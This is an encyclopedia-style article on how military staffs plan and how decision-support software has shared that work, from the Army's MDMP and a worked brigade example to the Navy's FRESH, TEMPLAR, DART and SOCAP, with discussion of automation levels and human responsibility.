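# Human-machine division of labour in military planning and decision support

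## How a military staff plans, and which parts a machine can take

Military planning turns an order from above into orders for the units below. A commander and staff officers study the task, the ground and the enemy, think of several ways to do the job, test them, and write down who does what, where and when. Since the 1980s armed forces, especially those of the United States, have tried to find out how much of this work computers can do. Their programs range from little more than shared electronic maps to systems, lately including language models, that write a plan on request. Most are decision support systems, which inform or recommend but leave the formal decision to a person.

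Two questions recur in work on machine-aided military planning: whether a machine can produce a sound plan, and whether people will and should rely on it. Both are hard to understand without some idea of how a staff plans unaided.

### From a mission to an order

US Army staffs use a seven-step method, the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists the steps as receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, analysing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing the order. The Army rewrote the underlying doctrine in *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) but kept the method.

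Suppose that at 0500 a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers with three battalions of tanks and infantry, to attack in 24 hours and seize a bridge. The staff condenses the order into a mission statement covering who, what, when, where and why: the brigade seizes the bridge not later than 1800 tomorrow so that the division can cross the river. The commander adds an intent, usually three to five sentences on the purpose, key tasks and end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Here the commander writes that the bridge must be captured intact, and that the ridge in front of it matters only as an obstacle.

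An enemy battalion of three companies defends the area. Two companies have dug in on the ridge west of the bridge, and one waits in reserve to the north. The staff now develops courses of action (COAs), each a candidate way of carrying out the mission:

- Two battalions storm the ridge and the third drives through to the bridge.
- One battalion pins down the defenders on the ridge with fire while the other two go round through a forest to the south, along a single track.
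- Borrowed helicopters land one company at the bridge by night, and the rest of the brigade fights its way through to it.

At this stage a COA consists of a sketch and a short text. The sketch shows the boundaries between units, known or suspected enemy positions, towns, obstacles, the line where the attack starts, the routes of advance, the objectives and the main effort. The text gives the mission and intent, the general scheme, a task and purpose for each subordinate unit, the concepts for artillery fire, protection and supply, and the main risks.

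The staff screens each COA with five questions: can the brigade do it with what it has, is it worth what the brigade would lose or risk, does it solve the problem legally and ethically, does it differ from the others, and is it complete? The commander drops the helicopter plan because a single company might have to hold out for hours against the enemy reserve. The assault on the ridge passes. If all companies are equally strong, two battalions of three companies each outnumber the defenders there by three to one, the Army's historical minimum for a deliberate attack. The U.S. Army adds that such comparisons are "subjective at best", since morale and the quality of leaders are hard to quantify.

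The staff then wargames each COA in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. In the forest plan, the first action sends two battalions down the track. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy commander and trying to win, moves the reserve company south and mines the track. The staff counters by putting engineers near the head of the column and having the artillery ready to cover them. The officer in charge then rules on the outcome and the losses, often using a calculator that compares the two sides' strength and estimates casualties.

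A recorder enters the results in a synchronization matrix, a table with time across the top and types of activity down the side. For the forest plan a much reduced one might look like this:

| | Start (0500) | Turn 1 (0500–1100) | Turn 2 (1100–1700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Two companies on ridge, one in reserve | Reserve moves south and mines track | Reserve defends bridge |
| 1st Battalion | Faces ridge | Pins defenders with fire | Stops them falling back to bridge |
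| 2nd and 3rd Battalions | Wait west of forest | Advance on track, 2nd leading | 2nd seizes bridge, 3rd guards the north |
| Artillery | In range of ridge | Fires on ridge, lays smoke at minefield | Fires on reserve company |
| Engineers | Behind lead company | Open a lane through the mines | Search bridge for explosives |
| Supply | Trucks loaded | Wait for track to clear | Refuel 2nd and 3rd Battalions |
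| Commander's decision | None | If track is still shut at 0900, send 3rd Battalion to the ridge | When to call the division forward |

The Army's brigade example has several dozen rows, including ones for weather, neighbouring units, civilian reactions and risk. It splits every turn into action, reaction and counteraction.

For the comparison, suppose the staff expects the assault on the ridge to take six hours and cause 120 casualties, and the forest route to take ten hours and cause 60. If the staff ranks the two COAs on each criterion and adds up the ranks, the COAs tie. The U.S. Army points out that this kind of scoring can make a gallon of fuel count as much as a casualty. The commander has to say whether time or casualties matter more. Both COAs meet the deadline, so the commander chooses the forest route. The staff then turns that COA's text into the core of the written order and its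 sketch into the order's map overlay.

### Who does the work, and how long it takes

In the usual setting described in *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), four or five officers, from captains to lieutenant colonels, work for several hours in a tent that extends from the back of their vehicles, with a larger staff in support. They draw on acetate sheets over paper maps. The wargaming step typically takes three or four people two to eight hours, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016).

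Alexander Kott contributed to both papers, so their estimates are hardly independent. But the Army's planning figures give a similar result. A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Two turns therefore take 1.5 to 2 hours for one COA and 4.5 to 6 hours for three.

The invented brigade does not have six hours. Under the U.S. Army's rule, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so the brigade staff gets eight of the 24 hours. The first three steps take roughly half of that, leaving about four hours for wargaming, comparison, the decision and the order. Wargaming even the two COAs that survived the screening would take three to four hours, so the staff has to cut something. It might wargame only one COA, or only the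 fight at the bridge. Larger headquarters can take much longer. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), a paper from the Army Research Laboratory and its partners, puts the time at days or weeks.

Staffs in a hurry leave things out. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalled a rehearsal for a night attack in Germany in which four companies were to follow the same route to the objective. One company commander asked in what order they would march, and the senior officers realised that they had never decided. Inexperience makes this worse. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, described battalion planners as often young and inexperienced, led by officers who have seldom taught a staff the process. The Army's lessons-learned centre issued a handbook to reverse what Kuczynski (2023), in *Military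 Decision-Making Process*, called negative trends in exercises. A fair trial of a planning machine compares it with staffs like these, at the hours they actually work, rather than with a textbook staff.

### Six ways to share the work

People and a computer can divide the work of planning the bridge attack in different ways, listed below from the least machine work to the most.

- The machine only displays information. Officers see the map, the units and the sketch on a shared screen and do all the planning themselves.
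- It calculates. Officers ask how long two battalions need to clear the forest track, or how far the fuel will go. In one of the Army's worked examples, 200,000 gallons keep a brigade moving for another 24 hours.
- It criticises a human plan. Officers write the plan and the program checks it, reporting for instance that two battalions share one track and that the plan gives no order of march.
- It elaborates a human concept. Officers decide to go round through the forest, and the program works out the detailed tasks, routes, timings and supplies. This is plan elaboration.
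- It builds the plan jointly with people, in what researchers call mixed-initiative planning. The program might put the engineers at the head of the column. An officer refuses, since those engineers have been awake for two days, and asks for another unit. The program then shows the delay that results.
- It generates the whole plan. Officers enter the mission, the forces and what they know of the enemy, and the program comes up with the forest route itself. This is plan generation.

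Display and calculation are already routine, and the 2020 staff guide assumes that staffs have digital maps and casualty calculators. The disagreement is over the other four, especially the step from elaboration to generation, where the plan's central idea no longer comes from a person.

### Work and authority

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had their own scale of automation before most planning programs existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels. In the version later researchers use, a person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At level 10 it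 decides and acts without regard to the person.

This ladder measures authority, whereas the six arrangements above describe how much of the work the machine does. A machine can do a lot of work with little authority. A program that generates the entire bridge attack and then waits for the commander's signature has no more power to act than one that proposes a refuelling point and waits. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly addressed this problem in 2000 by splitting automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowing each its own level. Display belongs to the first function, while calculation and, mostly, criticism belong to the second. Elaboration, joint planning and generation all involve selecting decisions, so the six-way division is still useful for telling them apart.

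Military debate usually describes authority in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if nothing proceeds until a person approves, and on the loop if the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. For example, a commander is in the loop if the brigade's software sends the order to the battalions only after the commander signs, and on the loop if it sends the order at 1300 unless the commander stops it. These terms fit levels 5 and 6 of the older scale quite closely. However, they describe a procedure, not how carefully anyone reads the plan. A signature is a weak safeguard when people have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

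### Planning by stored rules

A program could use the classical method in artificial intelligence to turn "go round through the forest" into a list of timed tasks. This method describes the state of the world, lists the actions that change it, and searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal. Kott and colleagues argued that such a description becomes too large and too hard to build for realistic military problems.

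Hierarchical task network planning avoids much of that search. Earl Sacerdoti at SRI International in California and Austin Tate at Edinburgh built early planners of this kind in the 1970s. The programmer stores rules, often called methods. Each names a task, the conditions under which the rule applies, the subtasks that replace the task, and any limits on their order or timing. The planner starts from a large task, finds a rule whose conditions hold, puts the subtasks in place of the task, and repeats this until only tasks remain that a unit can carry out directly. For the bridge attack, three steps might run as follows:

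1. The starting task is "2nd Battalion seizes the bridge by the forest track". A stored rule for seizing a distant objective replaces it with three subtasks: advance along the track, assault the bridge, secure the far bank.
2. The planner takes up "advance along the track". One rule covers a clear route and another a mined one. The wargame has put mines on the track, so the second rule applies and yields: move to the minefield, breach it, move on to the bridge.
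3. The planner takes up "breach the minefield". The rule calls for artillery fire on the defenders, smoke to blind them, engineers to open a lane, and a company to pass through and hold the far side. It also requires the smoke to start before the engineers move.

The planner, or a scheduling program linked to it, can now assign an artillery battery, an engineer company and a start time to each task. If no engineers are free, the planner can go back and try a second rule for mined routes, but without one it cannot produce a plan.

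The same machinery can elaborate a plan or generate one, depending on where it starts. It fills in the detail if the forest route is already chosen, but it can also choose the route itself if given only the task "seize the bridge" and stored rules for a frontal assault and for going round. It can choose only among the options its rules cover, and someone has to write those rules. Planning programs in the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative of the 1990s worked this way, and the Army's battle-planning program CADET used a closely related method.

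### Why automate, and why keep people

The oldest argument for automating staff work is that it saves time. Rasch and colleagues noted that staffs spend much of their day calculating distances, times and supplies, and re-entering the same information for each new product. Other programs cannot interpret the arrows on a planning slide, even though the slide is digital. Slow planning also separates planning from fighting, because a staff that needs hours to make a new plan cannot make one during a battle.

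A second argument is that staffs lack the time to examine enough options. The invented staff skipped a full wargame of its COAs because it lacked the two or three hours needed, and it never considered a fourth or fifth COA. A third argument is the amount to be coordinated. By Kott and colleagues' count, a division has to coordinate some 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons, and newer doctrine adds space and cyberspace to land, sea and air. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* describes synchronising all this as close to humanly impossible.

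In a February 2001 article for *Army* magazine, "Six Compelling Ideas on the Road to a Future Army", retired brigadier general Huba Wass de Czege and J. D. Biever argued that the Army needed fast new planning processes that would "establish a new division of labor between man and machine". They wanted decision aids to quickly offer suggestions and test alternative courses of action. The article was not binding, but researchers soon cited it. Rasch and colleagues did so in their 2002 account of a trial of decision aids at Fort Leavenworth, when discussing the areas of planning that computer aids might improve. Kott and colleagues later opened their paper with the passage on the division of labour.

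One reason to keep people in planning is that no calculation can settle the choice between 60 casualties and four hours. The answer depends on what the bridge is for and what the commander is prepared to lose. A program can apply weights that somebody has given it, but choosing those weights takes judgement. A separate reason is responsibility. The U.S. Army treats accepting risk as a function of command and leaves certain decisions to the commander alone, such as when to commit the reserve. Commanders must get their superior's approval for risks that might endanger the higher headquarters' mission. The Army can question, relieve or court-martial the person at each point in this chain, which it cannot do with software.

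People also know things that nobody has written down. The operations officer may know that the 3rd Battalion is slow at night, or that its new commander dislikes forests. But young planners often lack such knowledge too, and Rasch and colleagues suggested that decision aids could store experience and pass it on, so this argument for human planners is weaker than it first looks. The Army Research Laboratory added in a 2022 paper that people cope better than machines with deception and missing information, whereas programs had won at chess and Go, where the whole board is visible. Experiments can overturn that judgement, which was about the AI of its day, but not the argument from responsibility, which would hold even if the machine planned better than any staff.

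### Feasibility and acceptability

Feasibility, for a planning machine, is whether it can plan well enough in the time available. Acceptability is whether users, commanders, the law and the public will accept that it does. (The Army uses the same two words in its screening questions, but there they test a COA and have nothing to do with who or what produced it.)

Evidence that a machine's plan is feasible does not show that officers will accept it. If experienced officers rate a machine's plan for the bridge as highly as a staff's, without knowing who wrote which, that is evidence of feasibility. The brigade commander may still refuse the plan, perhaps because nobody can explain why the 3rd Battalion goes last, and a commander who cannot explain a plan will struggle to change it under fire. Officers may also accept a plan that is not feasible. They may like a program because it is quick and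 produces tidy tables, and sign a plan that sends the fuel trucks down a mined track. The number of corrections that officers make to a machine's plan is ambiguous too, because they may make few corrections either when the plan is good or when they are tired.

Acceptance can also mean either what officers will use or what they ought to use, and the two can differ. Before the Fort Leavenworth trial, Rasch and colleagues collected worries about decision aids. Some people feared that the aids would tie commanders to slow procedure or turn soldiers into computer operators, and others that they would make plans easier for the enemy to predict. Predictability can be tested by asking officers to guess what the machine will do. Dependence is harder to test. A computer with a hole in it is useless, whereas, in the words of an old Army joke, "a map with a hole in it is still a map". But a staff that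 has stopped practising with paper maps will discover how much it depends on the computer only when the computer fails.

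## The US Pacific Fleet's expert systems in the 1980s

In 1986 officers at the US Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor began testing a program that suggested substitutes for ships that had broken down. It came out of Strategic Computing, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 1983. DARPA committed $1 billion over a planned ten years, according to Fikes and Garvey (2020) in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and let applications follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Washington would pay only for something more concrete. He centred the proposal on three applications, according to the Good Science Project, which draws on a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic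 assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

DARPA first planned the Navy's system for a carrier battle group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) but soon turned this application into three projects. Fleet Command Center Battle Management served the headquarters at Pearl Harbor, Carrier Battle Group Battle Management was used at sea, and AirLand Battle Management was for the Army.

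All three relied on expert systems. An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers got from people who do the job well. For example, a fleet's rule might be that if a ship's air-search radar fails and its next mission requires one, the planner should look for another ship. Programmers could quickly build impressive programs from such rules, but Fikes and Garvey add that the rules could not replace an expert's decisions. One reason is that a plain if-then rule looks the same whether it records a cause or a coincidence.

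DARPA planned five expert systems for Pearl Harbor. One, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), was to monitor the readiness of ships and find replacements. The other four were to weigh American strength against the enemy's, simulate campaigns, draft operations plans and help devise strategy for the whole theatre. FRESH went into operation first, while officers were still testing some of the others.

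### What FRESH did when a ship broke down

The fullest description comes from a Navy officer who watched the program at work for a master's thesis, Sherwood (1988), in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*. One of the sample problems in the thesis concerns two warships, the *Jouett* and the *Chandler*, which the Navy has chosen to sail through the Sea of Okhotsk to assert a right of passage close to the Soviet Union. The *Chandler* then reports a propulsion fault that will take two weeks to repair. With FRESH, the staff could deal with it as follows:

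1. The report enters the database. Clerks typed in equipment failures by hand, while general readiness ratings arrived automatically every six hours.
2. FRESH compares the ship's rating with a threshold that the staff has set. The *Chandler* falls short, and FRESH raises an alert.
3. An officer asks for options. FRESH lists possible replacements, ranked by how well they could carry out the mission, which here calls for particular sonars, radars, missiles and helicopters. It also applies the Navy's limits on time away from home, normally six months deployed and then twelve months operating from the home port.
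4. FRESH explains the ranking. Sherwood thought that no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without this.
5. The officer asks what it would cost to send, say, the *Callaghan*, a ship of the same class. FRESH lists the operations that the *Callaghan* would miss and estimates the time and fuel for the voyage.
6. The officer tries out other assumptions, such as a second breakdown, without altering the real data.

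The staff then made the choice and gave the orders. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this falls between offering alternatives (level 2) and suggesting one (level 4). The program had no authority, and it did not need to devise a course of action because somebody had already decided what the ships were to do and why.

FRESH was much worse at drawing up schedules. According to the documentation, the fleet would derive its quarterly schedules from five-year ones. In practice the staff still spent weeks or months making the quarterly schedules by hand, and FRESH extended them into the future. It based the extensions on the maintenance plan of a group's main ship, usually a carrier, on the assumption that the escorts would always deploy with that ship. Destroyers need maintenance at different times from carriers, so Sherwood thought the escorts' schedules had little credibility beyond the first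 year.

### A test bed beside the headquarters

DARPA and the Navy set up a test bed in a room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. They isolated the test bed so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software there during development and told the developers, Texas Instruments and a smaller firm called BTG, what was wrong with it, rather than waiting years for a finished product built to a full specification.

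The team installed the hardware in 1985 and completed the test bed in March 1986. FRESH arrived for testing that June, and by the end of August the team had demonstrated it to leaders from DARPA and the Navy. New versions followed every 45 to 90 days. An engineer from Texas Instruments asked a few of the fleet's officers how they made decisions, and colleagues turned the answers into code. They began with small questions, such as whether one ship could replace another, and added harder ones later.

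Working this way exposed defects early. For example, the daily alert summary listed ships that were marginally ready or not ready for combat, but not the reason, so officers had to query the program again to find out whether a ship had lost an engine or only missed some training. The staff was working to correct this in 1988. Bad data was a harder problem. The database contained duplicates and blanks, and it listed every ship in a class as having the same equipment as the first one built. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. FRESH could therefore recommend a destroyer because of a radar that the ship did not carry. When an answer was wrong, the developers often could not tell whether the error was in the rules or the data, which almost doubled the time they needed to fix it.

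### From 15 hours to 90 minutes

The project's best-known result is that by 1987 some tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes. The Good Science Project, which repeats the figure, describes them only as certain planning tasks. They were probably jobs like replacing the *Chandler*, since FRESH was the system in operation. Sherwood saw something similar at Pearl Harbor, where updating casualty reports and deciding what to do about them had fallen from several hours to minutes. ("Casualty" here means broken equipment.)

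The Atlantic Fleet did the same work by hand. When one of its ships broke down, the staff searched a database of positions for nearby ships, used memory or reference books to work out what each one carried, and checked their schedules. This took several people a full working day or longer. Sherwood estimated that FRESH would need minutes. The comparison is rough, because he had no money to visit the Atlantic headquarters and relied on letters and telephone calls, and because nobody gave the two staffs the same problem.

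So the saving in time was real, but its size is uncertain. The reported times leave out the work of keeping the database up to date, such as copying each ship's weapons from its reports onto magnetic tape twice a week. They also do not measure the quality of the answer, and a replacement found in 90 minutes is of little use if it lacks the right sonar. The Navy could have measured quality through a blind comparison with an unaided staff. Sherwood did not attempt one because he was studying how to move the program to the Atlantic, not whether it worked.

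The ratio may understate the benefit. Atlantic schedulers rarely asked "what if" questions because each took so much labour, and they tended to wait until a ship was out of action before rearranging the schedule. Pacific officers could look for a substitute while a fault was still minor.

Evidence that officers relied on FRESH is weaker. The Good Science Project says the Pearl Harbor system had proved its worth by 1987. Sherwood, who mostly admired the system, wrote in March 1988 that its operational uses were "very limited". Its main daily use was the alert summary for the staff meeting, and the staff had shown little interest in having it monitor ships' secondary missions. The Atlantic schedulers were keener. Sherwood compared offering them FRESH to offering a tractor to a farmer who ploughs with a horse. They already wanted it to include NATO ships and to send revised schedules down the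 chain of command automatically, but they had not yet had to work with its database.

### The shipboard and Army projects

The carrier group's system grew out of work that Allen Newell and others at Carnegie Mellon University had been doing since the 1970s. The Navy put it aboard a ship in early 1986 and, after a few months of fleet exercises, concluded that a modified version would be useful. The ship took an improved version on a six-month tour later that year, although the prototype still could not keep up with events in real time.

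Its developers did not have the access that Texas Instruments had. Most of the Carnegie Mellon team had no security clearance, so they invented data that they hoped resembled the real data, delivered a new version of the system twice a year, and waited to hear how it had performed. The Navy compensated by sending staff to the university for long stays.

AirLand Battle Management, named after the Army's doctrine of the time, was meant to help corps staffs plan manoeuvre and fire support. This kind of planning is more like the attack on the bridge than the search for a spare destroyer. Fleet staff can search a limited list of ships for one with the required sonar, but corps staffs must plan for tens of thousands of soldiers, difficult ground, and an enemy who responds to each move. An expert system for a corps needs rules about tactics as well as availability, and experienced officers disagree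 far more about tactics.

### TEMPLAR and the air tasking order

The Air Force's TEMPLAR (Tactical Expert Mission Planner) had a much larger job than FRESH. The contractor TRW built it from 1985 to 1988, with DARPA funding, to help write the air tasking order. This document gives every aircraft in a theatre its missions, including targets, weapons, times, escorts, refuelling and radio call signs. *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)*, by its developers Siska, Press and Lipinski, describes an early form of mixed-initiative planning. The order consisted of forms on a screen, and either the officer or the program could fill in a field. TEMPLAR never overrode a person's entry. An officer could choose the aircraft for a strike, let the program complete the rest, then change the weapons and run it again.

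TEMPLAR could schedule a less important target before a more important one. If the most important target was an airbase and a less important missile site stood in front of it, the program planned the attack on the missile site first. It then added fighters for protection, aircraft to suppress air defences, and a reconnaissance flight if the tankers had fuel to spare.

That last rule came from the planners of the Ninth Air Force, TRW's designated experts. They added reconnaissance flights whether or not these made sense at that target, to reserve fuel until the day's real reconnaissance requests arrived. Without an explanation this looks like bad planning, and almost nobody had written such habits down. TRW had little access to the experts during the early and middle stages of the project, and received a complete walk-through of their work only near the end, when much of the design was already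 wrong. The programmers may have rewritten as much as 60% of the code, although a change of operating system caused some of this.

TRW delivered TEMPLAR in October 1988, and one copy eventually reached the Ninth Air Force's headquarters. Siska and colleagues called the project a success because it had shown that artificial intelligence could handle the full problem, but they acknowledged that the plans still needed thorough review by skilled planners. That review would not have been easy, since the program's explanation of a complete order ran to about 250 pages. Poor links to other Air Force computers also meant that staff might have to retype the data. The contract ended before anyone had evaluated TEMPLAR in operations. It also excluded replanning, which was what FRESH did best. DARPA and the same Air Force laboratory took up replanning in the 1990s with DART, a tool for planning the transport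 of forces.

### How much did closeness to users matter?

FRESH and TEMPLAR seem to support the lesson that developers should work alongside the people they are building for. Siska and colleagues drew the same lesson. They wished that experts had been with the project throughout its first six months and its last nine, and warned that passing questions through an intermediary was "a sure way to kill a project such as this".

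Frequent prototypes alone did not secure this. TRW delivered one about every 13 weeks, roughly as often as Pearl Harbor received updates, and came to regret it because preparing each version for outsiders and then holding sessions with the experts took about half the time. Pearl Harbor also had real data and officers close at hand between deliveries. Carnegie Mellon's shipboard project managed with invented data and naval visitors, which suggests that the officers mattered more than the data.

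But working closely with users was not enough when the task was too hard. The Air Force helped to pay for the Pilot's Associate, largely ran it from its own laboratory, and had contractors involve users throughout. In a 1988 demonstration, the software needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of simulated flight. That was on schedule, and faster computers would have helped. But the programmers also failed to make the software recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where the aircraft would end up. The project petered out around 1991.

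FRESH provides the best evidence that the task mattered. The program was good at replacing one ship in an existing schedule but poor at producing the schedule, even though the same developers worked on both tasks with the same officers, in the same room and with the same flawed database. Closeness to users therefore cannot explain the difference. When a ship needed replacing, people had already settled the mission and most of the fleet's movements, so FRESH only had to search a short list of ships. To produce a schedule, it had to work out the whole fleet's movements for years ahead, which is closer to what TEMPLAR attempted for aircraft over a single day.

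## The ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative in the 1990s

Around 1990 DARPA and the Air Force's laboratory in Rome, New York, which had both backed TEMPLAR, began funding a much broader research programme on planning software. According to *Crisis action planning and replanning using SIPE-2*, they wanted a new generation of planning and scheduling technology for military operations, especially in crises. The programme became known as the ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative because DARPA was called ARPA from 1993 to 1996.

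Universities and contractors in the United States and Britain did the work. They shared a software environment in which one group's program could call another's, and several used the same fictional island, Pacifica. Nothing about Pacifica was secret, so researchers without a security clearance could test their planners on evacuations and supply problems there and publish the results.

The sponsors also wanted officers to see the software early, so the initiative held periodic "integrated feasibility demonstrations", each of which combined several groups' programs and applied them to a realistic military problem. The first produced DART, which checked transport plans that people had written. The second, in early 1992, showed officers SOCAP, which could generate much of a plan itself. Later demonstrations dealt with evacuating civilians and planning air campaigns.

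### DART and the Gulf War

Sending a force overseas requires a transport plan, which American planners call time-phased force and deployment data. It lists each unit and shipment, with its origin, route, destination, priority and arrival date. The plan for a large operation has thousands of entries, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the available ships, aircraft and ports can deliver everything on time.

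Planners used DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to check whether a transport plan could meet its deadlines. Suppose six ships carrying a brigade's tanks reach a port on day 20, and the tanks must be ashore by day 24. If the port can unload two ships at a time and each ship takes two days, the last pair will finish on day 26. The planner could send three of the ships to a second port of the same size, and both ports would finish by day 24. But the second port may already be busy with another unit's ammunition, so the planner has to check the whole plan again.

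Before DART, such a check took about four days. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Fikes and Garvey's history, reports that planners with DART routinely finished within hours. The program combined the transport database with expert routines for analysing it, so a planner could change an entry and soon see the effect. Of the six ways to share the work, DART calculated and criticised, while people still wrote the plan and decided what to do about a late brigade.

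A simulation of this kind runs forwards, from a plan to its result. Planners often need to start with the result, such as the date a brigade must be ashore, and work out which ports and how many ships they need. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, who built a scheduling prototype called DITOPS, pointed out that simulations are hard to run backwards. Planners therefore had to settle connected questions one at a time and then test the answers together.

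DART reached its users unusually fast. An exercise in November 1989 had exposed bottlenecks in the military's planning systems. In November 1990, when American forces were already moving to Saudi Arabia, the contractors BBN and ISX proposed DART. The military asked for a prototype at once, and the developers built it in eight weeks. US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, received it in early 1991, at about the time the fighting began. Planners used it to plan the movement of units from bases in Europe to Saudi Arabia. Fikes and Garvey call DART the military's first major operational use of AI.

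Like the Pacific Fleet's FRESH, DART worked on real data after others had made the main decisions. Officers gave up very little by using it, because they had never wanted to check thousands of entries by hand.

### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

DART is best known for the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. By 1996 researchers in the initiative were citing a US Department of Commerce report that said DART had repaid the whole US government's investment in AI. Later accounts usually limit the claim to DARPA's investment and say DART had repaid it by 1995, citing articles from 2002 and 2004, one in a computing magazine and the other in the Army's *Military Review*. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute the claim to DARPA, which had an obvious interest in it.

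None of these versions includes a calculation. Strategic Computing alone had a planned budget of $1 billion, and although not all of that was for AI, thirty years of research must have cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. DART could not have saved that much in planners' working hours. It would have had to spare the military a great many flights and voyages, and measuring that would require an estimate of how the deployment would have gone without it. DART also arrived about five months after forces began moving to the Gulf in August 1990, which left less of the deployment for it to improve.

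Fikes and Garvey, who are generally proud of DARPA's record, write only of "significant savings". The claim may be true, but it remains an assertion by the sponsor that others have repeated. The cut from four days to hours has better support, although that figure also comes from DARPA.

### SOCAP: from a crisis to a joint plan

SRI International built SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, on SIPE-2, a planner that uses stored rules to break large tasks into smaller ones. SRI added maps and menus, along with knowledge of military operations taken from a teaching scenario at a staff college.

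The fullest account is by the project's leader, Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*. Officers gave SOCAP an assessment of the enemy, an analysis of the terrain, a list of available forces, and any constraints, such as which countries would allow overflights. They also gave it a goal. In the second demonstration this was to protect a country's territory, and the planning went through five levels:

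1. The officer chooses a type of mission, which determines the level of force. It might be a show of force or a full defence.
2. SOCAP creates a separate goal for each enemy threat. The officer and the program then select an operation to meet it, a unit to carry out the operation, and a place for the unit to go. If the threat comes from the terrain rather than a known enemy unit, SOCAP creates a goal for each important place on the enemy's likely routes.
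3. SOCAP adds the movements needed to bring those units into the country.
4. It adds intermediate stops, for example where large transport aircraft cannot land at the destination, and works out how long each movement takes.
5. It adds the remaining movements and their durations.

An officer who disliked the result could return to an earlier choice, such as the type of mission, and get a different course of action. The officer could also remove a threat or add a unit, and SOCAP would work out the consequences and highlight the actions that changed. It could do this because it recorded how actions depended on one another.

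SOCAP then passed its list of major units to another program, which added the supporting units and their transport needs. DART tested whether the whole force could arrive in time. A plan that otherwise looked sound could fail this test because there were too few ships.

SRI demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command in Tampa and at the Pentagon. Bienkowski wrote that this showed the feasibility of the approach "but not the operational effectiveness". Feasibility here meant that the software could work through a large joint plan and exchange data with DART. The demonstration did not compare SOCAP's plans with those of a staff, so it did not show whether they were any good.

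### What SOCAP could not do

The demonstration also exposed several weaknesses in SIPE-2, and SRI spent much of the next three years working on them. For example, the planner could put a flight before a landing, but it had no general way to check whether a long chain of movements fitted between two dates. SRI connected it to Tachyon, a General Electric program that checked the timings after each level of planning.

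SIPE-2 also handled scarce resources crudely. It might send several units to the same port, and the congestion would not be detected until the plan reached DART. SRI therefore added a component, borrowed from a scheduling system, that forecast bottlenecks while the plan was still being developed. Officers could view the forecast on a chart and reassign units themselves. They also wanted to tailor forces rather than accept a standard package, so another addition looked up the force used in the most similar earlier case and adjusted it to the new threat.

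SOCAP treated every threat as a separate goal, so it could assign three units to three enemy positions in the same valley, where a commander might send one. SRI never gave SOCAP a way to group threats by time or place.

Users of the original SIPE-2 could not choose which goal the program worked on next. SRI changed this and let officers add or delete goals during planning. Knowledge entry was harder to fix, because programmers had to question officers and then write every rule themselves. SRI saw that users needed an editor to write and test rules themselves, and developed one in a related project.

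Some critics doubted that more rules would help. They argued that commanders do not plan by breaking a mission down evenly, one level of detail at a time, and that SIPE-2 could not express principles such as unity of force. Bienkowski replied that the critics had overlooked SOCAP's most promising features, which were its ability to do tedious detailed planning, answer "what if" questions and prepare complicated input for programs like DART. This did not really rebut their objections, since those features are mostly reasons to use SOCAP for plan elaboration and do much less to show that it could come up with a good plan of its own.

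### The colonel and the black box

SRI's last experiment applied SOCAP to air campaign planning. ISX had built the Air Campaign Planning Tool, which led officers step by step from a campaign's objectives to a list of targets. Turning objectives into specific tasks took more than half the effort of a typical air plan, and much of it was tedious, so SRI had SOCAP do it. The test scenario was a confrontation across a demilitarised zone. The initial rules of engagement banned strikes within 5 kilometres of civilian population centres or more than 200 kilometres from the zone, and SOCAP had to produce tasks that complied with these rules.

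SOCAP ran automatically this time, working out the possible plans and returning them for the officer to choose from. But the two programs were built on different ideas of what a plan was. Officers using ISX's tool considered one objective at a time, whereas SIPE-2 planned for all of them together, because destroying an air defence site for one attack might help another. If an officer made a choice that conflicted with an earlier one, the software, unlike TEMPLAR, ignored the new choice and displayed a warning.

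In March 1995 SRI showed the combination to two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in Washington. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, liked the display of links between tasks but found the planner's actions hard to follow and was uncomfortable about handing control to a "black box". Plebanek wanted to know what criteria the program used and what each alternative would cost. Plebanek also suggested a different use for the technology, ranking the tasks by priority. At the time a low-ranking staff member did this by personal judgement.

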